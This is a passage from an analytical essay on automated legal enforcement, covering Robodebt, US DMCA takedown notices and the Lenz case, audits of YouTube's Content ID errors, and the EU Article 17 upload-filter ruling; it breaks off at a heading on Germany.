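People made these mistakes, and a clerk with a calculator could have wrongly averaged incomes too. Field points out in *What you need to know about the Robodebt report* that using algorithms to find overpayments was not new. Many of the commission's findings concern ministers and officials who ignored warnings. Shay and her colleagues also proposed fixing the speeding programs through better management, with careful specification and rigorous testing.

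Software can apply complex law accurately when its developers are careful. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* notes that Mlang, a tool that runs the French state's income tax rules, passed all 476 usable test cases for 2018 written by the tax administration's lawyers.

So the management explanation is largely right about what made Robodebt unlawful, but weaker on why the scheme reached so many people. *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* (Hartzog, Conti and colleagues, 2015), a later article by the team behind the speeding experiment, argues that automation cuts the cost of each case to almost nothing, which encourages authorities to pursue more cases. In welfare, though, automation mainly cuts the cost of the arithmetic. Getting old payslips from a former employer takes about as long as before. Gathering evidence then makes up most of the remaining cost of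 a correct decision, so an agency looking for savings has a strong reason to skip it.

Automation also repeats errors. A police officer who enforces the speed limit too strictly on a hill tickets a few drivers, but equally strict code affects everyone who drives up the hill. Robodebt applied one bad assumption to people with irregular incomes across the country and reached an average of roughly 7,500 people a month.

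A good specification doesn't fully solve this. Hartzog and colleagues point out that programmers must make every contextual decision in advance. An officer, by contrast, can decide after seeing the hill. The advantage of code is consistency, which they acknowledge can reduce bias and the abuse of discretion.

Similar failures elsewhere make it harder to blame Robodebt on a few Australian officials. *The Automated Administrative State* (2020) reports that programmers embedded erroneous rules in US benefits systems, more often than not by mistake or inattention. The systems kept no audit trail to show people why they had lost their benefits. *The Automated State* (2024) cites cases from Arkansas and Michigan, and one from the Netherlands, where the government resigned in 2021 over a child benefits scandal. These are the cases that made the news, so they can't show how often coded benefit rules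 fail.

Hartzog and colleagues propose that an authority that automates one stage of enforcement should keep human judgment at another. Under Robodebt, software could have flagged mismatches between tax records and reported earnings, and an official could have obtained payslips before demanding money. This would have given up much of the saving, and it would have worked only if the official examined more than the software's output, because a reviewer who only checked the division would have approved the warehouse worker's debt.

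## Automated takedown notices and the duty to consider fair use

Under American copyright law, an online platform usually removes material soon after a copyright holder complains, and the person who posted it has to object to get it back. Australia's Robodebt scheme similarly demanded money first and left people to find the payslips that would prove the government wrong. Software now sends most copyright complaints and, on the largest services, answers most of them too.

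### From notice to counter-notice

The procedure comes from section 512 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which Congress passed in 1998. It protects platforms from liability for their users' infringements if they remove material on request. The federal appeals court for the western states sets out the steps in the Ninth Circuit's *Lenz v. Universal Music*:

1. The copyright holder or its agent sends a notice identifying the work and the material it objects to. The notice must state a good-faith belief that the use "is not authorized by the copyright owner, its agent, or the law".
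2. The platform removes the material "expeditiously" and tells the user.
3. The user can send a counter-notice, stating under penalty of perjury a good-faith belief that the removal was a mistake.
4. The platform forwards the counter-notice and restores the material after 10 to 14 business days, unless the copyright holder sues first.
5. Anyone who "knowingly materially misrepresents" that material infringes, or that a platform removed it by mistake, is liable for damages.

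No judge sees the dispute unless somebody sues, and the incentives favour removal. Infringement can cost up to $150,000 per work, while someone who sends a false notice owes only the losses the victim can prove. Urban, Karaganis and Schofield (2016) questioned nearly three dozen online services and notice senders for *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice*, and one service described rejecting a notice as "betting the company". A sender also swears to less than a user who contests a removal. The sender swears only that it is authorised to act for the copyright owner, not that the material infringes.

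### The dancing baby

In February 2007 Stephanie Lenz posted a 29-second video on YouTube of her two young children dancing in the kitchen to Prince's "Let's Go Crazy". Universal, which enforced Prince's copyrights, had an assistant in its legal department search YouTube every day for his songs. The assistant looked for videos in which the song was recognisable, filled a significant part of the video or was its focus. His guidelines did not mention fair use.

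Universal included the video in a notice listing more than 200 videos, and YouTube took it down. Lenz's first counter-notice failed because it lacked a proper perjury statement. She then found a lawyer and sent a second one, and YouTube restored the video in mid-July, about six weeks after removing it. She then sued Universal for misrepresentation.

The assistant worked much as a classifier does, although no software was involved. He used the song's prominence as a proxy. Prominence shows that somebody used the music, but it is very little evidence of whether the use was fair.

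The Ninth Circuit held that fair use is "authorized by the law", so a copyright holder must consider it before sending a notice. It rejected Universal's argument that fair use only excuses infringement and that senders can therefore ignore it. The court also kept to its earlier ruling that the sender's belief must be sincere but need not be reasonable. If a sender honestly believes that a video isn't fair use, judges will defer to that belief even if they disagree with it. A sender who gives fair use only "lip service" is still liable.

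The majority left it to a jury to decide whether Universal's check for prominence was enough to form a good-faith belief about fair use. Judge Milan Smith would have ruled for Lenz without a trial. In his view, a company that knows it hasn't considered fair use also knows it has no basis for saying the video infringes.

### The passage about algorithms

The court's original opinion, published in September 2015, included a passage on software that it later deleted. MarTech's *US Court Ruling Doesn't Mean End To Automatic Takedown Notices Over Copyright* quotes the passage. "Without passing judgment", the judges wrote that algorithms appeared to be "a valid and good faith middle ground" for handling large volumes of content while still considering fair use. They gave an example from a brief supporting Lenz, in which a program could select a video for a notice if its pictures and sound both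 match the same copyrighted work and nearly all of the video comes from that work. According to Fulton's *Takedown Notices Must Consider Fair Use, Court Upholds*, people could then review what was left.

The passage on algorithms did not settle anything. Snell & Wilmer's *Copyright Holders Must Consider Fair Use Before Sending DMCA Takedown Notices* (2015) points out that Universal had not argued that it used an algorithm. In March 2016 the court issued an amended opinion without the passage. Fish & Richardson's *Ninth Circuit Issues Amended Opinion in Dancing Baby DMCA Notice and Takedown* reports that the court cut nearly two pages, including a statement that considering fair use "need not be searching or intensive". The amended opinion kept the duty to consider fair use, as WilmerHale's *"Dancing Baby" Decision Affects DMCA Notice-and-Takedown Provision* (2016) notes.

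The court did not explain the cuts in its order, so they leave open whether software is adequate. Davis Wright Tremaine's *9th Circuit Retcons Its Dancing Baby Fair Use Decision* (2016) observes that the court has not defined how careful a sender's review must be.

### What a program can "consider"

The deleted three-part test is a sensible way to find cases in which fair use is unlikely. It would not have flagged Lenz's video, because the footage was her own. Nor would it flag the film reviewer's twelve-minute video, since the ninety seconds she took from the film make up only an eighth of it. But the test is still a proxy, so it would flag a complete film posted as evidence in a lawsuit and miss a pirated film with a long introduction added.

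The law is concerned with the copyright holder's belief, though Fulton is right that a server "cannot store a good faith belief". A publisher can sincerely believe that complete novels on a pirate site are never fair use, and set its software to act on that belief for the whole class of cases. Holding one sincere belief about all short clips is much harder. Universal's own lawyer told the judges that fair use is "simply not a mechanistic exercise". He meant that checking for it would slow notices down too much, but his remark is also an argument against leaving the check to a program.

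A sender today could have a language model assess each video against the four fair use factors and record its reasons. The law gives the sender little incentive to do this well, since an honest belief protects the sender whether the model is good or bad. The law professor Eric Goldman made a similar point about human senders after the 2015 opinion, in *9th Circuit Sides With Fair Use in Dancing Baby Takedown Case*. He imagined a sender testifying that he had thought about fair use and decided it probably didn't apply, which seemed to be enough to end the case.

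Keeping good records might even hurt the sender. The court said a user can also win by proving "willful blindness", meaning the sender believed fair use was highly probable and deliberately avoided finding out. Lenz could not take that theory to trial because she had no evidence that Universal suspected fair use. If a sender stored a score of 0.9 for fair use and sent the notice anyway, the score would be that kind of evidence. A sender that ran no such check would have no score to hand over, but it would risk liability for not considering fair use at all.

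That risk appears small. *It Takes a Lot for 512(f) Claims to Survive* (Goldman, 2026) lists earlier misrepresentation claims, most of which failed. Some claims get further. *512(f) Claim Against Robo-Notice Sender Can Proceed* (Goldman, 2020) describes a case against Okularity, whose software searches for its clients' photographs and sends notices automatically. Okularity sent Instagram 48 notices about the magazine *Paper*. Instagram disabled the magazine's account, and Okularity then offered to settle for $1 million. In March 2021 a judge in the Central District of California refused to dismiss the magazine's claim (*Enttech Media Group LLC v. Okularity, Inc*, 2021). In a later case, a court accepted that a good-faith belief about fair use is a complete defence but would not dismiss the claim on that ground before hearing evidence (Loeb & Loeb, *Mishiyev v. UMG Recordings, Inc*, 2024).

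Courts may be stricter with users than with copyright owners. In *Does 512(f) Apply Differently to Counternotices Compared to Takedown Notices?*, Goldman discusses a man who sent counter-notices about videos he allegedly hadn't watched. The court treated this as a reason to let the case against him continue. Goldman contrasts him with copyright owners, who routinely send automated notices about works that nobody has looked at.

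### What 1,826 requests contained

Urban and colleagues also examined the notices themselves, using 108.3 million removal requests from May to October 2013 in Lumen, a public archive of such notices. About 99.8% concerned Google's web search, and nearly all appeared to be automated. They drew a random sample of 1,826 requests, and a team that included law students compared the work named in each request with the material the request targeted.

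They found that 28.4% of the requests raised clear questions about their validity. The main problems were these, and one request could have several:

| Problem | Share of sample | Estimate for all 108.3 million |
|---|---|---|
| Hard to locate the targeted material | 10.6% | 11.5 million |
| Possible fair use | 7.3% | 7.9 million |
| No clear identification of the copyrighted work | 4.6% | 5.0 million |
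| Material did not match the work | 4.2% | 4.5 million |

The mismatches were mostly errors in identifying the work, not errors of legal judgment. A request on behalf of the singer Usher targeted a film called *The House of Usher*, and one for the television series *Girls* targeted an episode of *New Girl*. The software had apparently searched for keywords. Programs that compare the files themselves, such as YouTube's Content ID, are much less likely to make this kind of mistake.

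The fair use figure is less certain because reviewers did not have the facts for a full analysis. They flagged requests that had features favouring fair use, typically because the target was a remix, a mashup or a cover version. A court might well reject many of these fair use defences.

The 28.4% is therefore a share of questionable requests, which newspapers and campaigners could easily mistake for a share of wrongful removals. Nova Southeastern University's *Google Funded Study Concludes Google Needs More Legal Protection* attacks the study on this point. It also objects that the data came overwhelmingly from Google, which had helped to pay for the study. The researchers disclosed Google's gift, said that it had no influence on the work, and warned against applying the results to other services. They also had reason to think their count was too low, because the targeted material was no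 longer available in 26% of cases and they assumed that those requests were valid unless something else suggested otherwise.

People did no better than the software in a separate sample of 1,732 requests to Google's image search, sent mostly by individuals and small businesses. Of these requests, 70.2% were questionable. One woman had sent more than half of the sample, mainly to remove written comments about her that copyright did not cover. Without her requests, 36.8% were questionable, still a higher share than for the automated notices. The comparison is rough because the individuals' requests targeted blogs and social media pages, while the automated notices mostly targeted pirate sites.

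### Five billion requests

According to TorrentFreak's *A DMCA "Bot War"*, Google Search processed more than five billion takedown requests in 2025. That is over twenty times the rate in the 2013 data. Link-Busters, which works for many large book publishers, sent about 3.2 billion of the 2025 requests.

| Outcome in 2025 | Share of requests |
|---|---|
| Removed from search results | about 54% |
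| Not in Google's index | about 35% |
| Already reported | about 8% |
| No action | about 3% |

Google says its teams carefully review valid notices, but it received about 14 million requests a day. Spending thirty seconds on each would require more than 14,000 reviewers working eight hours every day, and thirty seconds is not long enough to judge fair use. TorrentFreak reasonably supposes that an algorithm approves most requests unless something looks clearly wrong.

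The 3% is a poor measure of the senders' error rate, partly because the total includes duplicates and requests about pages that Google had not indexed. Google blocks those pages in advance in case they appear later, and they accounted for more than a third of requests. Without them and the duplicates, Google refused about 5% of the remainder. Counting everything that Google did not remove as an error would overstate the rate. TorrentFreak's *Google Highlights DMCA Abuse in New Copyright Transparency Report* shows that Google took nothing down for about 10% of requests in an earlier year, but over half of those were duplicates.

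A bigger problem is that Google can refuse a request only if it notices a problem. Google says it may decline a request because the request lacks information, the page doesn't contain the work, somebody is misusing the process, or the use is fair. A request with too little information may still concern a pirated film, and a mistaken request that nobody notices counts as a removal. TorrentFreak reports that Google is good at protecting well-known sites such as Wikipedia and the *New York Times*, which leaves smaller sites more exposed to mistaken removals.

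Suppose that 1,000 requests concern indexed pages and 80 of them are wrong. Google refuses 30 of the 80, plus 20 valid requests that lack detail, so it refuses 5% of requests while 8% are wrong. Now suppose senders add 80 more wrong requests, all aimed at obscure blogs, and Google refuses none of them. The share of wrong requests rises to about 15%, but the refusal rate falls to 4.6%.

### Who bears the mistakes

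The case for automated notices depends on which sites they target. About 70% of the requests in the 2013 web search sample targeted torrent sites, which help people share files, or search engines for downloadable files. Link-Busters mostly targets shadow libraries, which offer unauthorised copies of books. Fair use hardly arises when a site offers a complete novel to anyone, and because so few of the targeted copies are lawful, even crude software will usually be right. Some errors are also harmless. The episode of *New Girl* may well have been an unauthorised copy too, and some senders kept reporting links to file-sharing sites that had closed months earlier.

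Large senders told Urban and colleagues that people should check a site before software targets it and review it again from time to time. Where they do, a person makes the important judgment once for the whole site, and the software applies it to each notice. This works for a site devoted to piracy, but it works badly for a video platform or a blog host, where the web addresses of a review and a pirated copy may differ only in the last few characters.

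Critics accept that most notices concern pirated material and worry about everyone else whose material is removed. Counter-notices are meant to protect these users, but online services told Urban and colleagues that users rarely send them. To send one, users must give the copyright holder their name and address, and they fear a lawsuit from a large company. Search engines have no legal duty to tell a site's owner about a removal. Google says it accepts counter-notices and informs owners who have registered with its webmaster service, but that it often doesn't know who runs a site. It processes removal requests in about six hours on average, so a small blog could lose its place in the search results before its owner hears of the complaint.

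The people most willing to object to a takedown notice may be those who face the least risk of being sued. One copyright holder that had sent Google nearly 9,000 notices had received seven counter-notices in two years. Two concerned its own administrative errors, and the other five came from Russian or Ukrainian torrent sites that knew it would not sue them in those countries. A low number of counter-notices is therefore no better evidence of accuracy than a low refusal rate.

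If only one removal in a thousand was wrong in 2025, senders could correctly claim 99.9% accuracy even though Google had wrongly removed about 2.7 million links. Husovec (2018) argues in *The Promises of Algorithmic Copyright Enforcement* that platforms should accept automated notices only from senders that meet quality conditions, and that those that don't should face effective sanctions. He prefers this to making platforms keep material down permanently, which European lawmakers were then considering.

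His proposal depends on measuring the quality of requests, which can't be judged from refusals or counter-notices. People would have to check a random sample of requests, as Urban and colleagues did. That is feasible even now, because the margin of error depends on the sample's size and hardly at all on whether it is drawn from a hundred million requests or five billion. A sample as large as theirs would contain about 18 mistakes if it came from a sender with an error rate of one in a hundred, and about two if the rate were one in a thousand, which is enough to tell the two senders apart. But their sample mixed all senders together, so checking individual senders would take a new sample for each, with requests about pirate sites counted separately from the rest.

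## YouTube's Content ID

Few copyright actions on YouTube are formal takedown notices. In 2025, 99.48% went through Content ID, a private matching system that YouTube runs for approved rightsholders, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025*. That year 7,626 rightsholders had access and 4,454 used it. YouTube reserves Content ID for film studios, publishers and others whose work is heavily reposted, and expects them to have a dedicated team with expert knowledge. Everyone else has to use a web form or a simpler tool.

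Content ID is good at matching, but it has much less information about whether anybody is legally entitled to claim a video.

### From reference file to claim

A recorded song usually has two copyrights, one in the composition and one in the recording. Bach's compositions are out of copyright, so anyone may record them, but a pianist who does so gets a copyright in that recording.

A rightsholder gives YouTube a reference file, such as a finished film or an album track, and YouTube turns it into a fingerprint, a compact numerical description of its sound or pictures. A typical audio fingerprint records which frequencies are loudest at each moment, so it still matches after somebody compresses the file or talks over it. This kind of fingerprint identifies a particular recording, but Content ID also matches melodies, so it can link a new performance to a song in its library.

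The system then compares uploads with the library. When it finds a match, it makes a claim automatically and applies a setting that the rightsholder chose in advance. As YouTube's *Learn about Content ID claims* explains, the setting can

- block the video;
- monetise it, which means running advertisements and keeping the revenue or sometimes sharing it with the uploader; or
- track its viewing figures.

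The setting can differ between countries. Rightsholders chose to monetise over 90% of claims in 2025, and TorrentFreak puts their total advertising revenue from Content ID at more than $12 billion by the end of 2024. YouTube overrides the rightsholder's choice in one case, by blocking any one- to three-minute vertical video that has an active claim.

If the film studio has uploaded its film to Content ID, the system will find the ninety seconds used in the reviewer's video and apply the setting the studio chose, perhaps years before she made the review. If that setting is "monetise", the studio could collect the advertising revenue from the twelve-minute video, even though it made only an eighth of it.

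Like any classifier, the matching software has to trade missed copies against false matches. Uploaders mirror the picture, change its colours or shift the pitch of the sound to avoid detection. YouTube says the software has to recognise these altered copies without also matching works that are merely similar. It still misses some copies. TechSpot's *YouTube hosts thousands of pirated films and TV shows* describes unauthorised uploads with over 250 million views in total, many of them full films from major studios. More than 200,000 people had watched a copy of Disney's *Lilo & Stitch* remake by the time the film opened in cinemas.

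### Who decides a dispute

An uploader who thinks a claim is wrong can dispute it, but the dispute goes to the claimant. YouTube tells users that it "doesn't mediate copyright disputes".

| Stage | What happens | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Content ID finds a match and applies the preset choice | Software, on the rightsholder's settings |
| Dispute | The claimant has 30 days to release the claim, reinstate it or request removal | The claimant |
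| Appeal | The claimant has 7 days to release the claim or request removal | The claimant |
| Formal removal | YouTube takes the video down and gives the channel a copyright strike if the request is valid | YouTube, which checks the request |
| Counter-notice | YouTube restores the video unless the rightsholder sues | A court, if there is a lawsuit |

A Content ID claim does not result in a strike, but a valid removal request does, and a channel with several strikes can lose its account. YouTube's *Appeal a Content ID claim* says that if a claim blocked the video, the uploader may be able to skip the dispute stage and appeal immediately.

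In 2025, 10,698 claims reached the point where the rightsholder had to sue or drop the claim, and fewer than 1% of those led to a lawsuit. That is less than one lawsuit for every 23 million claims, so judges have almost no opportunity to correct the system.

YouTube itself can also stop an uploader from getting that far. *How an AI Content Mill Put a Real Musician Through Copyright Hell* (Gault, 2026) describes the case of Samantha Shokin, a musician who had recorded a Bulgarian folk song in the public domain, meaning that nobody owns the song. In October 2026 she found that a company called Media Nov Records had got her recording removed. YouTube refused both of her counter-notices, saying it was unclear whether she had a valid reason for filing. The company later withdrew its claim, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Music Company Running 500 YouTube Channels* (2026). This was a formal removal,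 not a Content ID claim, but a Content ID dispute can also end in a formal removal.

### What the dispute figures measure

Content ID made 2,502,941,368 claims in 2025. Uploaders disputed 12,840,608 of them, or 0.51%, and 67.42% of those disputes ended in the uploader's favour. That is about 8.7 million reversed claims, or one claim in 289. Uploaders who appealed after losing a dispute won 75% of the time.

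A reversed claim may have been correct. According to YouTube, the uploader wins a dispute if the claimant releases the claim or does not respond in time. A record label therefore loses its claim to a pirated album if it ignores the dispute. Someone who falsely claims a Bach prelude can also keep the claim by rejecting the dispute, unless the uploader appeals.

The bigger gap in the figures is the number of mistakes among the 2.49 billion claims that nobody disputed. YouTube doesn't publish an error rate for these claims and may not know it.

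| Assumed error rate among undisputed claims | Wrong claims that nobody disputed |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.5 million |
| 1% | 24.9 million |
| 10% | 249 million |

All three rates are compatible with everything YouTube has reported about disputes.

YouTube presents the low dispute rate as a good sign. Its 2021 post on the first of these reports, *Access for all, a balanced ecosystem, and powerful tools*, stressed that disputes were rare, particularly with automatic detection tools. A post on the Kluwer Copyright Blog, *YouTube's first Copyright Transparency Report 2021* (2022), similarly argued that the share of unjustified claims depends largely on who is claiming, and that few disputes arise where YouTube admits only experienced rightsholders. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital rights group, replied that the rate is low because creators are afraid to dispute claims. EFF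 had heard from creators who would not contest even matches on material they had the right to use, because a rejected dispute could lead to a removal request, a strike and eventually the loss of their channel. One music reviewer accepted every claim, and lost most or all of his direct income from those videos, because disputing the claims would have taken months.

The creators' accounts show that some wrong claims go undisputed, but not how many. The risk creators fear is also hard to measure. Few disputes reach the final stage, but that count excludes uploaders who gave up after receiving a removal request.

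A comparison with YouTube's web form gives EFF some support. Uploaders contested 9.9% of web form removals in 2025, almost twenty times the rate for Content ID claims. One reason is that the form attracts worse claims. YouTube judged more than 6% of the requests to be likely false assertions of ownership. Uploaders' incentives also differ. After a formal removal, the video is already offline and the channel may already have a strike, so the uploader has less to lose by objecting. After a typical Content ID claim, the video stays up, and someone who posted a birthday party with a song in the background may not care who earns a few cents from it.

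Some rightsholders can claim videos by hand when the software finds no match. In 2024 uploaders disputed 1.13% of manual claims and 0.54% of automatic ones, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.2 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2024*. The people making manual claims only get the videos that the software missed, which include very brief uses of a work, so the lower dispute rate for automatic claims doesn't show that software judges better than people.

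Uploaders can also end a claim without disputing it. Since November 2026, creators in most countries outside the European Economic Area have been able to replace a claimed song with one of four AI-generated instrumental tracks, which removes the claim (Rijo, 2026, *YouTube gives creators 4 AI tracks to clear music copyright claims*). A creator with a good defence may find this easier than arguing, and the claim is then counted in the statistics as undisputed.

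### Evidence from outside YouTube

Researchers who want an error rate therefore have to collect their own data. Gray and Suzor (2020), in *Playing with machines*, used machine learning to study enforcement across 76.7 million YouTube videos. Data on that scale can show which types of content are removed most often and whether Content ID or formal notices led to the removals, but not whether the law required a particular removal. Most Content ID claims don't appear in removal data at all, because the video stays online.

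In *Out of Tune?*, Bechtold, Arnorsson and Peukert avoided this problem by using music whose legal status they already knew. They uploaded more than 10,000 private videos and recorded how Content ID responded. Bechtold presented the audit at a conference in August 2025, and the law professor Rebecca Tushnet published her notes on the talk in *IPSC* (2025).

One test used classical compositions that were clearly out of copyright, in recordings that their owners had released under Creative Commons licences, which permit reuse in advance. Nobody was entitled to claim these videos, but Content ID flagged 45% of them. The paper attributes this to "copyright trolls", meaning people who claim works they don't own. A member of the audience pointed out that "fraudsters" would be more accurate, since a troll enforces rights that exist. One claimant made three times as many claims as the next most frequent,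 Universal. Bechtold suggested that such claimants go unchallenged because users who lose only a share of advertising revenue may not bother to complain.

Another test used 4,000 tracks from Spotify, chosen to cover popular and obscure music from large and small labels. Content ID claimed 54.6% of them. Four claimants made more than half of the claims, and enforcement was 37.5% higher for the major labels than for smaller ones. Many small labels don't qualify for Content ID, so they have to send takedown notices or pay a distributor 20% to 30% of the revenue.

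The 45.4% may not all be under-enforcement, as the paper calls it, because a copyright owner may be happy to let people use a song. Tushnet also asked whether some of the obscure tracks really came from small labels. Streaming services may commission cheap music to fill playlists, and nobody would have much reason to look for it on YouTube.

The team also tested compositions whose copyright had expired in the United States but not in the EU. For a song published in 1928 by a composer who died in 1960, US copyright ended at the close of 2023, 95 years after publication, while EU copyright lasts until the end of 2030, 70 years after the composer's death. A correct claim would apply in the EU but not in the United States. In 60% of such cases, Content ID flagged the video worldwide. The software can apply different settings in different countries, so the error came from the information or settings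 it received.

Bechtold and colleagues conclude that the technology is advanced and that the errors come mainly from the arrangements around it, especially the rules about who gets access. They are probably right about false ownership and copyright terms, since better fingerprints would not reveal who owns a song or when its composer died. But some of the 45% may have been incorrect matches rather than correct matches with a false owner. In the discussion, Bechtold agreed that Content ID always analyses a recording, even when the claim concerns a composition, and he left open how well it can separate the two. Pianists who play the same Bach prelude as written will sound a lot alike, and Berkowitz (2022), in *Classical Musicians v. Copyright Bots*, argues that such systems treat a freelance musician's performance as identical to a record label's if the two sound alike.

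The audit's 45% is the share of one kind of lawful upload that Content ID flags, while YouTube's 0.51% is the share of all claims that somebody disputes. At a false positive rate of 45%, it would take about 56 million such uploads in a year to make even 1% of the 2025 claims wrong. Content ID could therefore be right about nearly all of its claims and still be very unreliable for classical musicians, most of whose repertoire is in the public domain.

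### Facts that a database could supply

The audit did not involve fair use. Determining whether a copyright has expired is mostly a matter of applying rules, and software can do it if it has the dates, just as Robodebt could have calculated debts correctly from fortnightly earnings.

Content ID can wrongly flag new recordings of old works. *Dear Google* (2021) describes a recording, which its writer helped to make, of a Gilbert and Sullivan opera first published in the 1870s. Content ID flagged four segments for using the melodies of "copyrighted" songs. The writer had won every earlier dispute over such claims, but new ones kept coming. Labels can't easily prevent these claims either. Naxos, which represents about 2.5 million classical tracks, told the Daily Herald that it is "at the mercy of automation" in protecting the labels it works for.

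Content ID also has no reliable way to check who owns a work. In *Beyond Algorithms*, Raso, who works in rights management, writes that "anyone can apply ownership to anything", with a few exceptions. Presumably they need access to Content ID, but a distributor can provide it. Music Business Worldwide's *A folk musician had her voice cloned by AI* (2026) describes how somebody uploaded videos through the distributor Vydia, kept them private, and used them to claim the YouTube videos of Murphy Campbell, a folk singer from North Carolina. YouTube told her that she was now sharing revenue with the copyright owners of the music in her own video. The songs are in the public domain, so the only copyright involved was in her recordings.

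Vydia's founder, Roy LaManna, insisted that a claim requires an exact match. If so, the software identified the music correctly. He said somebody had noticed that Campbell's recordings were missing from the databases distributors use to identify music, and had registered them first. Vydia released the claims and banned the user. LaManna also said that only 0.02% of the more than six million claims Vydia had made were invalid, which would be about 1,200. But that counts only the claims Vydia found to be invalid, and Campbell's case became known because she objected.

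False ownership claims can arise without fraud. *Takedowns Over Classical Composers Highlight Problems Of Automated Content Filtering* (Cox, 2018) describes news channels that uploaded their own broadcasts, which included public-domain NASA footage. Content ID then flagged the footage as belonging to the channels.

Licences cause a similar problem. EFF reports that people lose income or have videos blocked over music they have paid to use. For example, two film-makers may license the same background music. If one of them submits a finished film as a reference file, Content ID can correctly match the other's film to it, even though both had permission to use the music.

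YouTube could reduce all of these errors without solving any hard legal question. It could ask for proof before it accepts a claim to own a folk song, or store a composer's date of death alongside the reference file. At the audit talk, Barton Beebe asked from the audience whether YouTube could go further. Bechtold replied that large companies had been involved for two decades and that the present arrangement might simply reflect the balance their interests had reached. More checking may cost those companies more than it is worth to them, and the uploaders who would benefit from it do not pay for the system.

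### Facts that need interpretation

Better data would not settle the film reviewer's case, because the studio owns the film, its copyright is in force, and the match is correct. The unresolved question is whether she is criticising the scene, and the matching software does not analyse what she says about it.

The guitar teachers interviewed by Marketplace (2022) are in a similar position. Major labels claimed their lessons, although the teachers played the riffs themselves. This avoids copying the recording but still uses the composition, which someone may well own. The teachers' best argument is that they play a few bars to show students how it is done. An identical performance in a concert video would produce the same melody match, but the defence would be much weaker.

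EFF describes creators editing their videos to satisfy the filter instead of the law, the effect Burk worried about. *Copyright callouts and the promise of creator-driven platform governance* (Hallinan, Reynolds and Rothenstein, 2024) studies videos in which other creators challenge claims and criticise the system in front of their audiences. This can work for somebody with many followers, but it is not much use to someone with few, such as a piano student.

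YouTube has since extended the claim-and-dispute model to privacy. In August 2026 it added four dispute categories for claims that a video uses an AI-made likeness of a real person, according to *YouTube adds 4 dispute categories for AI likeness claims that block videos* (Rijo, 2026). These claims offer no revenue share, so a mistaken one blocks the video, though it does not give the uploader a strike. Recognising a face is again a matching task, and it does not establish whether the video is a parody or whether the person agreed to it.

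YouTube's Copyright Match Tool already leaves the decision about a match to a person. It shows rightsholders possible copies and lets them leave a video up, request its removal or contact the uploader, and 173,338 rightsholders used it in 2025. YouTube says it labels matches in which the picture is the same but the sound is different, as often happens in "reaction videos", and matches that cover only part of a work. Both labels would apply to the film review if the reviewer talks over a silent clip. The labels do not establish fair use, but the studio could use them to decide which videos to watch before claiming.

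The 4,454 active rightsholders averaged about 1,540 claims a day each in 2025. At that rate, three or four employees per rightsholder could give every claim a minute, but a minute is too short to judge fair use, and the largest claimants have far more than 1,540 claims a day. If the software sent employees only the videos in which somebody speaks over a short clip, they could spend longer on each.

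## Europe's upload-filter law and its length thresholds

Article 17 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive requires YouTube and similar platforms to block some uploads and not to block others. A directive sets goals that member states must meet through their own laws, and Germany has tried to reconcile the two duties by setting numerical limits that software can check, such as 15 seconds of film.

### A duty to block and a duty not to

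Article 17, which sits under the directive's title *Measures to achieve a well-functioning marketplace for copyright*, covers services that profit from organising and promoting large amounts of copyrighted material uploaded by their users. Non-profit encyclopedias and online marketplaces are among the exclusions. American law mainly requires a platform to respond to notices. Article 17 treats the platform as making the uploads available to the public itself, so it needs the copyright holders' permission. Without permission, it is liable for infringing uploads unless it can show that it has

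- made best efforts to obtain permission;
- made best efforts to keep specific works off its service, once the rightsholders have supplied the necessary information; and
- removed works promptly after a well-supported notice, and made best efforts to stop people from uploading them again.

Under paragraph 7, the measures that platforms and rightsholders take together must not make lawful uploads unavailable. Every member state must also let users upload copyrighted material without a licence under the exceptions for quotation, criticism, review, caricature, parody and pastiche. Under paragraph 9, platforms must deal with complaints without undue delay, a person must review decisions to block or remove uploads, and users must be able to go to court.

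A lawyer who watched every upload could try to satisfy both duties, but matching software can't, because a pirated scene and a parody of it may contain the same footage. Suppose 1,000 uploads contain scenes from one film, and 900 are plain copies while 100 are lawful reviews and parodies. A filter that blocks every match stops all 1,000. If it blocks only videos that consist mostly of the film, it might let through 80 of the lawful videos, but also 60 copies padded with other footage. It would still block a parody that keeps the film's footage and replaces the dialogue.

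### Poland's challenge

In May 2019 Poland asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) to annul the duty to prevent uploads, arguing that it forced platforms to filter and that filters would block lawful speech. In *Poland v European Parliament and Council* (2022), the court accepted much of this argument but upheld Article 17.

The court agreed that platforms have to check uploads before publication and that large platforms need automatic tools for this. At the hearing, none of the EU institutions or governments defending the law could name an alternative to such tools. The court also agreed that these checks restrict freedom of expression, and it held the EU legislature responsible for that restriction, not just the companies that run the filters.

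The court upheld the law because of its safeguards. Platforms need only make "best efforts" to block unlawful uploads, but they must ensure that lawful uploads stay available. The court also repeated a principle from an earlier case about filtering on a social network, that a filter that "might not distinguish adequately between unlawful content and lawful content" is incompatible with freedom of expression if it could block lawful communications. The judges noted that lawfulness depends on copyright exceptions, which vary between member states, and on whether a work is in the public domain.

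Read literally, this would rule out every filter in use. The court avoided that conclusion by limiting what a filter has to decide. It held that a platform cannot be required to prevent an upload if finding it unlawful would take an "independent assessment" of the content and the possible exceptions. For such uploads, the rightsholder may have to send a notice with enough information for the platform to recognise the infringement "without a detailed legal examination".

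France and Spain defended a simpler system in which the platform blocks every match and users complain afterwards. Henrik Saugmandsgaard Øe, the Advocate General who advised the court on the case, objected that many users don't know enough law to tell whether they have grounds for a complaint, so they would give up. He added that much online material is topical, so a parody of Monday's speech may interest nobody by the time a reviewer restores it. The court cited his analysis when it held that Article 17 does not allow measures that block lawful content at upload.

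The judgment gives no figure for how well a filter must distinguish lawful from unlawful content. It can't require zero wrongful blocks, since the court also relied on complaint procedures for cases in which platforms make mistakes. The Advocate General accepted that effective copyright protection may justify some overblocking, as long as it doesn't affect a "significant amount" of lawful content, but he didn't specify an acceptable error rate either.

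Brieske and Peukert, in *Coming into Force, not Coming into Effect?* (2022), describe a fairly solid consensus by the time of the ruling that no available technology could judge an upload's lawfulness to the standard the law requires, and that filters should therefore block only manifest infringements. Suggested signs of a manifest infringement included the length of the upload, the share of it that matched a reference file, and how far the user had altered the work. Language models have since become much better at recognising jokes, but that may not change what the law can require. The ban on requiring platforms to make an independent assessment also reflects the Advocate General's worry that they lack the independence to judge legality when deciding one way exposes them to heavy liability.

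### Germany's presumption

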